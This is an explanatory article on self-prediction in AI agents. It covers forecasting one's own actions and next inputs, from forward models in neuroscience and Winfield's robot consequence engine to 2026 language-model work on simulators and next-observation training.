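# Self-prediction in AI systems: simulating one's own next output and next input before acting

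## What it means to predict one's own next input

Self-prediction in AI is a system's forecast of its own behaviour, checked against what the system then does. It matters most for systems that act in a loop, where each new input depends partly on the system's last output. For example, a ticket-booking program that receives a request for Friday looks up Friday's trains and gets back a list. If it looked up Saturday by mistake, it would get a different list. A good forecast of the next input therefore usually needs a forecast of the output as well.

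A simulation module is the part of a system that makes such forecasts before the system acts. The term "introspective simulation module" refers to a design rather than any one established system. Research groups have built versions of it for different purposes, mostly under other names.

### The parts of the loop

Most of the systems discussed here contain a language model. This is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To write a sentence, the surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model takes in at any moment is its context, which normally holds the instructions, the person's messages and whatever the model has written so far. Many models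 also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a person or program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely.

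An agent is a system that chooses actions and receives their results. A language-model agent is a language model plus software that carries out the model's outputs, for instance by running a command or searching the web, and adds the results to the model's context. An agent's next input is whatever it receives after acting, such as a tool result, a new observation or a person's reply.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. What counts as one action depends on the scale. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026), a study of whether language models can predict themselves, treats the sequence of tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action. For an agent in a loop, it is more natural to count everything the model writes before it receives its next input as one action, and "action" has that meaning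 from here on.

### Two factors

Write h for the history, meaning all inputs and outputs so far, a for an action, and o for the next input. The probability of each next input is then

P(o | h) = Σₐ policy(a | h) × world(o | h, a)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over every action the system might take. Each term is the probability that the system takes an action multiplied by the probability that this action brings about o. This is the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown, and the only unusual feature is that the unknown is the system's own action. Both kinds of probability are standard in reinforcement learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a map from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment as a map from a history plus an action to probabilities of what the agent then perceives.

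The policy factor is a system's knowledge of itself, and the world factor, which a world model supplies, is its knowledge of everything else.

Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a server. It will run a delete command with probability 0.8 and ask its user first with probability 0.2. The server refuses the command with probability 0.25. If asking the user never produces a refusal, the agent's predicted probability that its next input is a refusal is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The probability of a confirmation that the files are gone is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the probability of a reply from the user is 0.20.

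If the agent's simulation module wrongly puts the chance of running the command at 0.4, its forecast of a refusal drops to 0.10, even though its knowledge of the server is perfect. If the module is right about the agent but puts the server's refusal rate at 0.5, the forecast is 0.40. If it makes both mistakes, the forecast is 0.20 again, which is correct. An accurate forecast of the next input therefore does not by itself show that a system can predict its own actions, and experimenters who care about the difference have to test the two estimates separately.

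Once the agent has settled on the delete command, the sum reduces to the world factor, so the forecast probability of a refusal is 0.25. Any system that drafts an action and predicts its result before deciding whether to take it also needs only the world factor, so it can forecast one step ahead without knowing its own habits.

An agent that looks two steps ahead also has to account for its own later actions. If its command to delete files is refused, it might give up, ask for permission, or try again with higher privileges, and whether the files are deleted depends on which it does. A planner can search through every possible sequence of later actions, but the compute this takes grows very quickly. It can instead predict what it would actually do.

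### Leaving oneself out, and putting oneself in

Much of machine learning deals with the world factor alone. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained networks on ten Atari games, a car-racing game and three-dimensional mazes to predict the screen for hundreds of time steps ahead. Their simulator takes the actions as given, from recorded play in one test and from a live human player in another, so it did not have to predict what the player would do. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, also at DeepMind, argue more generally in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that in control engineering and reinforcement learning the agent is never part of the probabilistic model, and its actions only select which forecast applies.

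AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent, has the same omission. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans the best response. No computer can run it exactly, but it serves as a standard of comparison. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its model places the agent outside the world, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite.

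The variant Self-AIXI restores the policy factor. It predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all future action sequences. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the result as an interaction between a self-model and an environment-model that replaces planning entirely. The paper fairly compares this with people, who make plans but do not know which strategy they will end up following.

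*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of candidate policies and raises the weight of those that predicted the agent's past actions well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mixture holds two equally weighted policies, one that runs the delete command 90% of the time and another that runs it 50% of the time. The forecast probability that the agent will run the command is then 0.7. If the agent runs it, the weights shift to about 0.64 and 0.36, and the forecast for the next similar case rises to about 0.76. An outsider with the same log of actions could do this calculation without access to the agent's internals. Much of the experimental work on language models tests whether they have better information for predicting themselves than such a log provides.

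Meulemans and colleagues go further and stop separating the factors. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings, and predict inputs and their own actions jointly. They call this joint prediction "self-prediction", a broader use of the term than the one here. Under this approach, an agent can change its estimate of the world by learning what it does itself. Their clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent that finds itself cooperating has very strong evidence that its copy is cooperating too.

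Ortega and colleagues give an example in which the same kind of inference is clearly a mistake. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictive model is trained on recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings leave out what the expert was told. Every recorded choice leads to the prize, so the model correctly predicts that the expert will find it. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks each one with probability one half and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own arbitrary choice as evidence about where the prize is.

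Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, so the system may learn from an action's effects but not from the fact that it took the action. In the formula, the world factor has to be the probability of o when this system takes action a, which can differ from how often o followed a in someone else's records. This requires knowing what caused what in those records, which may not be possible to tell from the records alone.

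The two results conflict less than they seem to. In a forecast, an action is evidence about a hidden fact if the two have a common cause when the system itself is choosing. An agent and its copy run the same program, so their choices have a common cause. The box was filled by a coin toss that the model has no information about, so its contents and the model's action do not. Whether an agent should also *choose* according to such evidence is a separate, older dispute between evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues favour, and causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about.

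### Why next-token prediction is not enough

A language model already predicts its next input in one sense, since pretraining teaches it to predict the next token. But its predictions during pretraining don't change the text. If the model gives a low probability to the word "refused" where that word comes next, the word and the sentence after it stay the same. The model therefore learns what tends to follow text that other people wrote, rather than how its own output affects what comes next.

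When the model is in use, its own tokens join the context, and it predicts the continuation of a text that it partly wrote. For a single token, the policy factor needs no extra computation, because the model's probabilities for the next token are its policy. But those probabilities don't directly give the chance that a whole reply will contain, say, a delete command. One can estimate that chance by running the model a hundred times and counting, or by asking the model. According to one hypothesis, self-simulation, the model would answer by internally computing the reply it would give and checking it for the command.

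Similarly, if the software did not stop a model at the end of a tool command, the model could go on to write a plausible but invented result. A language model therefore has some ability to predict both its own next output and its next input, in the same network and in the same format. Meulemans and colleagues complain that current practice mostly wastes this ability, because after pretraining, developers use the predictor as a starting point for a policy and train it by trial and reward, rather than using it to predict a changing future.

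In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compared language models with living things using active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which organisms both perceive and act to reduce prediction error, the difference between what they predict and what they then sense. They argued that language models mainly lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, because new models came out about once a year and most of what a deployed model did never reached the training of the next one. They also noted that a deployed model's outputs go into the same stream as its inputs, with no built-in mark of which is which, and likened this to a person who cannot tell his own actions from outside influences.

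Part of that description is out of date. An agent that runs a command now often has the result in its context seconds later, although its weights usually don't change. Kulveit and colleagues expected a tighter feedback loop to make models more aware of themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post from July 2026, similarly argues that a good predictor whose outputs have consequences should learn to anticipate its own actions. According to the post, a full mathematical model of this is still missing. Both arguments are theoretical, and experiments are needed to test them.

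### Forward models and the efference copy

Biologists studied self-caused input long before AI researchers did. When you turn your eyes, the image on your retina shifts just as it would if the room had moved, yet the room appears to stand still. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each outgoing movement command, called the efference copy, and uses it to separate sensations the animal caused from those that come from outside. Ortega and colleagues describe the efference copy as a natural parallel to their rule about interventions, and Kulveit and colleagues found that language models lack such a label for the inputs they cause.

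In the 1990s Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani, Michael Jordan, Chris Miall and others developed the idea of a forward model, a mechanism that uses the efference copy to predict what a movement will feel and look like. Movement needs a forward model because the senses are slow. According to *Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve*, feedback about the state of a limb is roughly 100 milliseconds old, so the forward model has to combine it with a copy of the latest command to work out where the limb will be. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* reports that the brain corrects for variation in its own commands even during rapid eye movements, when it has no usable feedback.

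Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008), in *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, studied a woman, JD, who had lost much of the sense of where her limbs were. Without seeing her hand, she could move it to a landmark and from there reach accurately to a target. When someone else moved her hand to the landmark, her reaching was severely impaired. This suggests that her brain used her own movement command to work out where her hand had gone. The study covers only one patient, but the result fits well with the other evidence.

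Forward models also explain why people cannot easily tickle themselves. The brain cancels input it has predicted accurately, which leaves more capacity for unexpected input. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) reviews supporting evidence from rodent recordings, in which neurons in the visual cortex respond when what the animal sees does not match its own running.

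A forward model supplies the world factor in the formula, since it predicts the result of a command the brain has already issued. Naphade and colleagues liken a language model's ability to predict its own next few words to a forward model in motor control. This popular comparison is a little loose, because predicting which words the model will produce is a matter of policy, whereas a forward model takes the action as given.

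A closer relative is neuroscientist Germund Hesslow's simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, builds the theory from three assumptions. The brain can start an action and suppress it before any muscle moves. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as an outside stimulus would. And a suppressed action can evoke the perception that would normally have followed, which then prompts another suppressed action, and so on in a chain of any length. Someone who imagines going to Paris pictures the Eiffel Tower, and may then imagine walking towards it. Each link in the chain involves both factors, what the person would do and what they would perceive as a result.

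The evidence for suppressed action is good. Imagining a hand movement activates the front of the brain's motor system without the final output stage, and one patient with damage to both parietal lobes, asked only to imagine moving a hand, moved it without noticing. Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for the link from action to imagined perception, the part that matters most for forecasting. He also insists that the brain has no separate simulator and simulates with the same machinery it uses to act and perceive. Engineers can either use the acting model to forecast or train a second model to do it.

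### What a system may predict

The literature has no canonical system, partly because researchers mean different things by "self" and "input". Six prediction targets cover nearly all of the work.

| What the system predicts | Example | Where it sits in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's response | What a command will print | World factor |
| A person's reply | Whether the user will accept a proposed date | World factor, with a person in it |
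| Its own answer | Which of two options it will pick | Policy factor |
| Its tendencies | How often it gives way when a user objects | Policy factor, averaged over many histories |
| Its success | Whether the program it is about to write will pass the tests | Both |
| Its internal states | Which concept is active in its network | Neither: the computation behind the policy |

Learning to predict facts of the last four kinds is self-modelling. The best-known experiments on predicting a system's own answers are in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection. Naphade and colleagues classify the facts in a similar way, separating near-term outputs, long-run behaviour and internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer.

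Metacognition overlaps with the lower half of the table but also requires control. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, defines it as the ability to monitor and control one's internal states, so a system that forecasts failure and then carries on regardless is only monitoring. Ackerman also warns against taking a model's word about its own states. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce convincing talk about its inner life by drawing on that writing. Anyone can check a forecast about a command, a reply or an answer against what happens. To check a model's report on its internal states, researchers have to measure inside the network, or insert something there and see whether the model reports it.

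## How a simulation module fits into an agent's loop

A simulation module adds work before each of an agent's actions and a comparison after it, so one turn of the loop has seven steps.

1. **Propose.** The agent lists k candidate actions.
2. **Forecast.** For each candidate, the module predicts the next input without carrying out the action.
3. **Score.** The agent, or a separate program, rates how good each predicted result would be.
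4. **Act, revise or stop.** The agent takes the best candidate, changes it and returns to step 2, or stops, for instance to ask a person.
5. **Receive.** If the agent acts, the real next input arrives.
6. **Compare.** The module computes the prediction error.
7. **Use the error.** If the error is small, the agent carries on. If it is large, the agent can re-plan, or the system can correct whatever produced the forecast.

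The agent clearing old files from a server can either run the delete command or ask the user first. Suppose a successful deletion scores 10, a refusal −2 and a reply from the user 6. The server refuses a quarter of the time, so the delete command scores 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, and the agent runs it. If a better module also forecasts a 5% chance that the command will remove a file someone still needs, which scores −100, the command's score falls to 0.70 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) + 0.25 × (−2) = 1.5, and the agent should ask. A module that misses rare but very harmful results can be right 95% of the time and still lead to the wrong choice.

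The agent also has to keep its forecasts apart from its experience. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action at each step and whether to run it in the real environment or a simulator. A simulated action leaves the real state unchanged, but its predicted result goes into the same record as the real results, labeled as simulated. Without the label, a language model could later mistake its own guess for something that had happened.

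### Prediction error as an alarm or a teaching signal

When a forecast is a number, the prediction error is the difference between the forecast and the actual value. When it is a probability, the usual measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual input. If the module gives a refusal a probability of 0.25 and a confirmation 0.75, a refusal has −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits of surprise and a confirmation has about 0.4 bits. Text forecasts are harder to score because two error messages can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The system then needs to use a judge that compares meanings or compare a single property, such as whether the command succeeded.

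Even if the agent correctly forecasts a refusal rate of one in four, its surprise should average about 0.8 bits per attempt, so one refusal is weak evidence against the forecast. Ten refusals in a row add up to 20 bits, where the forecast implied about 8, which suggests the forecast is wrong. A sensible alarm therefore responds to surprise beyond what the forecast implies.

A prediction error can serve as an alarm that changes what the agent does next, or as a teaching signal that changes the forecaster. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a useful rule for choosing between them in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed. If a plan fails, the agent can first re-plan with its existing model. It should revise the model when predictions fail systematically and re-planning doesn't help.

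To learn from an error, the system also has to identify whether its forecast of the action or of the next input was wrong. If the module forecast that the agent would delete the files and succeed, but the agent asked the user instead, the user's reply doesn't show how the server would have responded to the deletion. The module should compare the real input with its forecast for the action the agent took, and check its forecast of the action separately. This requires logging the forecasts for each candidate action.

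### Design choices

A module can forecast the full next input, a property of it, or a compressed internal state. For an agent that runs commands, the full input is the exact text the server will print. Producing it takes many tokens, but a person can check the forecast line by line. Forecasting a property, such as whether the server will refuse the command, takes far fewer tokens but misses problems that the property doesn't cover. A compressed state is a set of numbers inside a network that summarises the situation. People can't read it directly, but it suits longer forecasts because the network can update it many times without producing each input along the way. Chiappa and colleagues built a version of their game simulator this way, which saves a lot of computation when only the effect of a whole sequence of actions matters.

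The module can be the same model prompted twice, a separate simulator, or a skill that developers train into the model's weights. Prompting the same model needs no extra training, but the forecaster then has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. A model that does not know the files are locked will propose deleting them and then forecast success. A separate simulator can contain information the agent lacks. For some software, it can be a copy of the environment where the command runs without doing harm, but someone has to build that copy and keep it up to date. Training the skill into the weights, for instance by training on next observations, avoids a separate component. Qian and colleagues consider this expensive and hard to carry over between model families, but they also find prompted foresight rigid.

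The module can run at every step or only when a trigger fires. Most steps are routine, so a trigger saves a lot of computation. It might fire before a command that the agent can't undo, or after a large prediction error. But if the trigger misses a dangerous action, the module never examines it. Chu and colleagues suggest that an agent should make quick one-step predictions by default and simulate several steps when it has to compare sequences of actions or check that a plan obeys the rules of its domain. Other designs pair a fast solver with a monitor. All of these designs have to balance the computation a forecast takes against its benefit.

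Finally, the module may choose the action, send a draft back for revision, veto it, or only alert a person. The more authority it has, the more damage a wrong forecast can do. A module that can only veto cannot start anything harmful, but sometimes doing nothing is harmful. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot with a simple if-then rule for such cases. Normally the robot chooses among the actions it forecasts to be safe. If it forecasts that a person is about to fall into a hole, it may instead collide with the person, since a collision does less harm than the fall.

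### A robot that simulates itself

That robot contained a consequence engine, a design by Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England. Christian Blum, then a doctoral student at Humboldt University in Berlin, put it on small wheeled robots called e-pucks in 2014. The engine is a standard robot simulator that contains the arena, the other robots and the robot itself. The simulated robot runs the same control code as the real one, so the engine gets the policy factor by copying the policy and doesn't have to learn it.

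In the main test in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), one e-puck robot had to cross a 2.2-metre arena while five others moved about in it, standing in for pedestrians absorbed in their phones. Each candidate action was to head for a point on a grid, and points nearer the goal had higher values. For each candidate, the engine simulated the movements of all the robots, including their reactions to the walls and to each other. If the simulation showed another robot coming within 22 centimetres of it, the engine applied a penalty far larger than any of the values. The robot then took the action with the highest remaining value.

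The engine updated its results twice a second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each update could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough for 30 actions of 10 seconds each. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) gives the same figures as typical of such robots. In the arena test, the researchers reduced computation by ignoring goals and other robots outside an "attention area" around the engine's own robot, and the engine ran about nine simulations per update on average.

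Over 54 runs with real robots, the share of time that another robot spent inside the safety distance fell from 25.2% without the engine to 2.0% with it. The path was 37% longer with the engine, and the journey took 61% longer. Winfield later summarised the results more favourably in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), writing that the danger falls to zero with a relatively small increase in distance. The test conditions also favoured the engine. A motion-capture system supplied nearly perfect positions, the engine had the other robots' control code, and the robot it was compared with drove straight ahead and swerved only at the last few centimetres.

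In Winfield's original account, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), the engine runs alongside the controller and can only rule out bad actions, and the robot works without it. Later versions can do more. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a humanoid robot whose engine runs every few seconds and can interrupt the controller's plan and set new goals. The humanoid's engine also tests only a sample of the possible actions, whereas the e-puck engine tests every action on its grid, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

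At each update, the arena engine discards its old simulations and starts again from the robots' latest positions. This limits the damage from a bad forecast, but the engine does not compute a prediction error, so it does not learn from its mistakes. Winfield describes a test that shows why this matters. Two robots, each with an engine, approached each other, and each engine assumed that the other robot would keep going straight. In four runs out of five they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and did the awkward dance that people sometimes do on a pavement. Each forecast was wrong because it did not account for the other robot's forecasting.

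### An agent that forecasts in words

A language model can do the same job without a physics simulator. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) uses one small language model, Qwen3-4B, for every role in the loop. The agent plays three grid puzzles: Minesweeper, Frozen Lake (cross a grid without falling into a hole) and Sokoban (push a box onto a target). It starts with a list of available actions but none of the rules, and it receives a reward only if it wins.

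Before each move, the model writes an assessment of the current position, then predicts the next state and reward for candidate moves. On one Minesweeper board, it predicted that opening one cell would win the game and that opening any of three others would expose a mine, then opened the winning cell. According to the method section, the agent simulates every available action, but the published prompt covers only the two most promising ones.

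Every five games, the model also reads records of wins and losses and writes a new set of rules and a strategy guide, which go into its prompt for later games. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights. The agent's success rate reached 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. An untrained baseline given the true rules of Minesweeper reached 26% in that game.

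The comparison with the baseline does not show that forecasting helped, because the baseline also lacked reinforcement learning. A better test kept the training and varied the rulebook. Without a rulebook, success in Minesweeper stayed low. When the model wrote its rules once and never revised them, the agent improved at first and then got worse. This is good evidence for revising the rules, but it does not isolate the effect of the forecasts. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent that wrote no forecasts, and its training failed completely, but that agent wrote no reasoning of any kind.

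The agent learns from outcomes, never directly from prediction error. Its records contain states, actions and rewards but no forecasts, so the model can't check which predictions failed when it revises its rules. In one rulebook for Frozen Lake, the model wrote both that a player cannot move into a hole and that moving into one loses the game. The contradiction probably does little harm, since either rule gives the agent a reason to avoid holes. An agent that logged its forecasts could find the error the first time it fell into a hole.

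### A robot that re-learns its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used prediction error to teach a four-legged robot how its limbs fitted together. The robot, which had eight motorised joints, made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for 15 simulated bodies that could explain the readings. It then found the movement for which those 15 models gave the most different predictions, performed it, and used the new readings to improve the models. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to design a way of walking.

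Choosing movements by disagreement made learning more efficient. The robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random and did about as much computation. The researchers then removed part of one leg, and the robot started modelling again from its best earlier model. Its estimates of the shortened leg's length were wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. With the new model it designed a different gait and kept moving forward. This second search was easier than the first because the program kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and varied only their sizes.

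Each trial took 16 physical movements and roughly 260,000 simulated ones. Learning by physical trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of real tests, which are slow and can damage the machine. As Winfield points out, the model represents the robot's body but not its environment. Although it is a model of the self, it belongs to the world factor, because the robot already knows which command it is sending and has to learn how its body will respond.

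### Counting the calls

Simulation on this scale is practical when each simulated movement takes a fraction of a second of simple computation. It takes much more compute when each forecast is a call to a large language model. Suppose an agent uses one call to propose three candidate actions, one call per action to forecast its result, and one call per result to score it. With one step of look-ahead, the agent makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 calls before acting, where an ordinary agent makes one.

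Looking further ahead multiplies the number of calls, because each predicted result needs its own k candidate actions. A full search to depth d needs k + k² + … + kᵈ forecasts. With three candidates and three steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 forecasts. The agent also needs 13 calls to propose actions and 27 to score the final states, for a total of 79 calls per real action.

Self-prediction can sharply reduce the number of calls. The agent still simulates each of the k first actions, but after each one it follows only the action it predicts it would take next. This takes k × d forecasts, or 9 in the example. One call to propose the first actions, six to predict the agent's own later actions and three to score the results bring the total to 19.

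| Steps ahead (3 candidates) | Calls, full search | Calls, following one's own predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 79 | 19 |
| 5 | 727 | 31 |

The consequence engine simulates each candidate action for about ten seconds, assuming the robot sticks to it. The real robot can change its action every half second, so ten seconds contain 20 decisions. With 30 options at each decision, a full search would have to cover about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences. The engine avoids that search by relying on a prediction of the robot's own behavior. If the robot would actually do something else at step two, the rest of the simulation describes a future that won't happen.

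The number of model calls is only a rough measure of the compute a system uses. The Cogito, Ergo Ludo agent assesses the position, forecasts and chooses in one response, so it makes one call no matter how many candidate actions it considers, but each one makes the response longer. When results are uncertain, a system may also need several samples per forecast, which multiplies the compute further.

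### How errors build up

Errors also accumulate as a simulation gets longer. If each simulated step is right with probability 0.95, a ten-step forecast is entirely right about 60% of the time and a twenty-step forecast about 36% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the simulation never recovers from one. Neither assumption is exactly true, but most systems do become less reliable over longer forecasts.

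Measurements on the e-puck robots show that the simulator isn't always the main source of prediction error. The researchers recorded six robots for about eight minutes and compared their real paths with simulated ones. The typical error, as a share of distance travelled, grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The most likely cause was a misalignment of about three degrees between the tracking system's coordinates and the arena, which mattered far more than flaws in the simulated physics. A good simulator can therefore still make large errors if it starts from a slightly wrong state.

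A learned simulator also has to continue from its own predictions, which may be slightly wrong, and training only on real inputs doesn't prepare it for this. Chiappa and colleagues found that simulators trained this way did poorly over long stretches in most of their Atari games. Training on long runs of the simulator's own predictions improved long-range accuracy but often made near-term predictions blurrier, so a designer who knows how far ahead the agent needs to look can choose the training to suit.

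Longer forecasts can also do harm even when they are accurate. In a crowded arena, almost any action eventually leads to a close encounter, so an engine that simulated far enough ahead would penalise every option and leave the robot no useful choice. One fix is to give later dangers less weight. The e-puck engine instead varied how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action looked safe, its next simulation ran 50% longer. If it looked dangerous, the engine shortened the simulation by 20% and reran it immediately.

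### From learned simulators to language-model agents

The idea of planning with an internal model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that an organism with a small model of the world in its head could try out alternatives before acting. By 2017, neural networks could learn such models from raw images, as Chiappa and colleagues did for games. That year, DeepMind researchers built imagination-augmented agents, which took simulated futures as an extra input to the policy and could learn how much to rely on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by searching ahead using rules its designers had given it. Its successor MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, learned its own model to search with. As Wang and colleagues describe it, MuZero predicts future rewards, the value of future positions and its own policy, all in a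 compressed state, so it contains both factors. The Dreamer algorithm learns by practising inside its model, and the same settings work on tasks from Atari to Minecraft.

Language-model agents have so far gained much less from simulators. Qian and colleagues tested nine models that accept text and images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, on two grid puzzles, navigation through 3D scenes and control of a robot arm. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. When the models could use it freely, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models and stayed the same for one. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two points. GPT-5's best result was on Frozen Lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

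How often a model used the simulator had little to do with whether it benefited. Llama 4 Maverick called it in more than 99% of the tasks and lost 8 points, the largest drop. GPT-5 called it in about a fifth of them, and never used it on a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator. When the models were required to simulate before acting, their average success on every interactive task was lower than with no simulator.

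Qian and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is using forecasts. The models simulated at the wrong moments, misread the results or failed to turn them into a plan. Many got stuck in loops of simulating and re-planning. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often. The paper attributes this to unresolved confusion, although harder tasks would produce the same pattern.

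The paper does not test another possible explanation for its results. In the published algorithm, a simulated step counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates often has fewer real moves left. The newest model tested, GPT-5, is also more than a year old now, and the researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Still, GPT-5 gained only one point on average with a perfect forecaster available, so accurate forecasts were not enough to improve the models of 2025 by much.

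Qian and colleagues suggest that future agents have separate components for deciding when to simulate, checking whether results match expectations, and remembering the goal. They also recommend rewarding agents during training for useful simulations and penalizing them for repeated ones.

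## Predicting what a tool or environment will return

Most of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested did worse with a perfect simulator than without one. An alternative is to train the network that chooses the actions to predict their results too. In next-observation prediction, a model reads the history and an action and predicts what the environment will return. This trains the world factor of the formula, in the hope that an agent with better forecasts will choose better actions.

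Several research groups trained agents this way in 2026, and the agents got better at their tasks, but it is much less clear that better forecasts caused the improvement.

Most of this work uses ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent gets a task, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can, and types commands to open things, pick them up and move around. After each command, the game prints a short description of what happened.

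### Teaching a model to forecast

The obvious method is supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers record what the environment returned after each action and train the model to give that exact text a high probability. This can badly hurt the model's performance. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and its success rate on ALFWorld tasks outside the training domain fell from 15.6% to 2.1%. They suspect, but did not test, that the model learned surface patterns in the game's text and little about how the game works.

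*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) replaced the exact-text requirement with a looser one. In this method, RWML, the model reasons about an action, writes a forecast of the next observation, and receives a reward:

reward = 1 if sim(E(forecast), E(observation)) > η, and 0 otherwise

E is an embedding model, a fixed network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The function sim measures how similar two lists are, and η is a threshold, for example 0.8. A forecast can therefore earn the reward without matching the actual output word for word.

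The training algorithm, GRPO, collects several forecasts for the same situation and scores them relative to each other. Suppose three of eight forecasts pass the test, so the average reward is 0.375. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each passing forecast a score of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. Training then makes the passing forecasts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that situation.

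Embeddings can miss small differences that matter. If a forecast of a booking record gets only the date wrong, its embedding will be nearly identical to the real record's. RWML can also use other measures, and the RWML paper recommends an embedding distance for ordinary language and a distance that compares structure for structured outputs.

RWML raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, averaged over three runs, although the training never rewarded the model for completing a task.

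Self-distillation gives more detailed feedback than RWML's reward, which only scores the forecast as a whole. The student writes a forecast, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the same prompt with the true next observation added. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of the forecast. If the student writes that a drawer is empty when it contains a pen, the teacher will probably give the word "empty" a low probability, so the feedback shows where the forecast went wrong.

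### Making the agent commit to a forecast

In RWML, the model practises on transitions that researchers collected beforehand, and it forecasts the results of actions it did not choose. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, made forecasting part of acting. Their main task is to design molecules that score well on five properties, such as how easy they are to make. The agent proposes a molecule, writes down the five values and the overall score it expects, and only then may call the program that calculates them. Each step earns a reward that combines the molecule's score with the accuracy of the forecast:

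reward = (1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error)

The number α sets how much accuracy counts. The reward for a whole attempt is the reward of its best step.

Rewarding accuracy can make an agent prefer actions whose results are easy to predict. If α is 0.5, so that score and accuracy count equally, a dull molecule with a score of 0.2 and a perfect forecast earns a reward of 0.6. An unusual molecule with a score of 0.8 and a prediction error of 0.7 earns only 0.55. Designers should therefore keep α small, or use the forecasts only to help the agent choose actions.

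The paper's comparisons suggest that forecasting helped mostly while the agent was choosing what to do. Each version could evaluate 3,000 molecules, and the prompt set a target overall score of 4.2. An agent built on Qwen3-8B that could use the tools but made no forecasts reached an average best score of 4.07 over five runs. The same agent reached 4.33 when it had to forecast first, without further training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 4.39, but that gain is within the noise because scores varied by about 0.1 from run to run. The training also rewarded good molecules as well as accurate forecasts, so one can't attribute the gain to prediction error.

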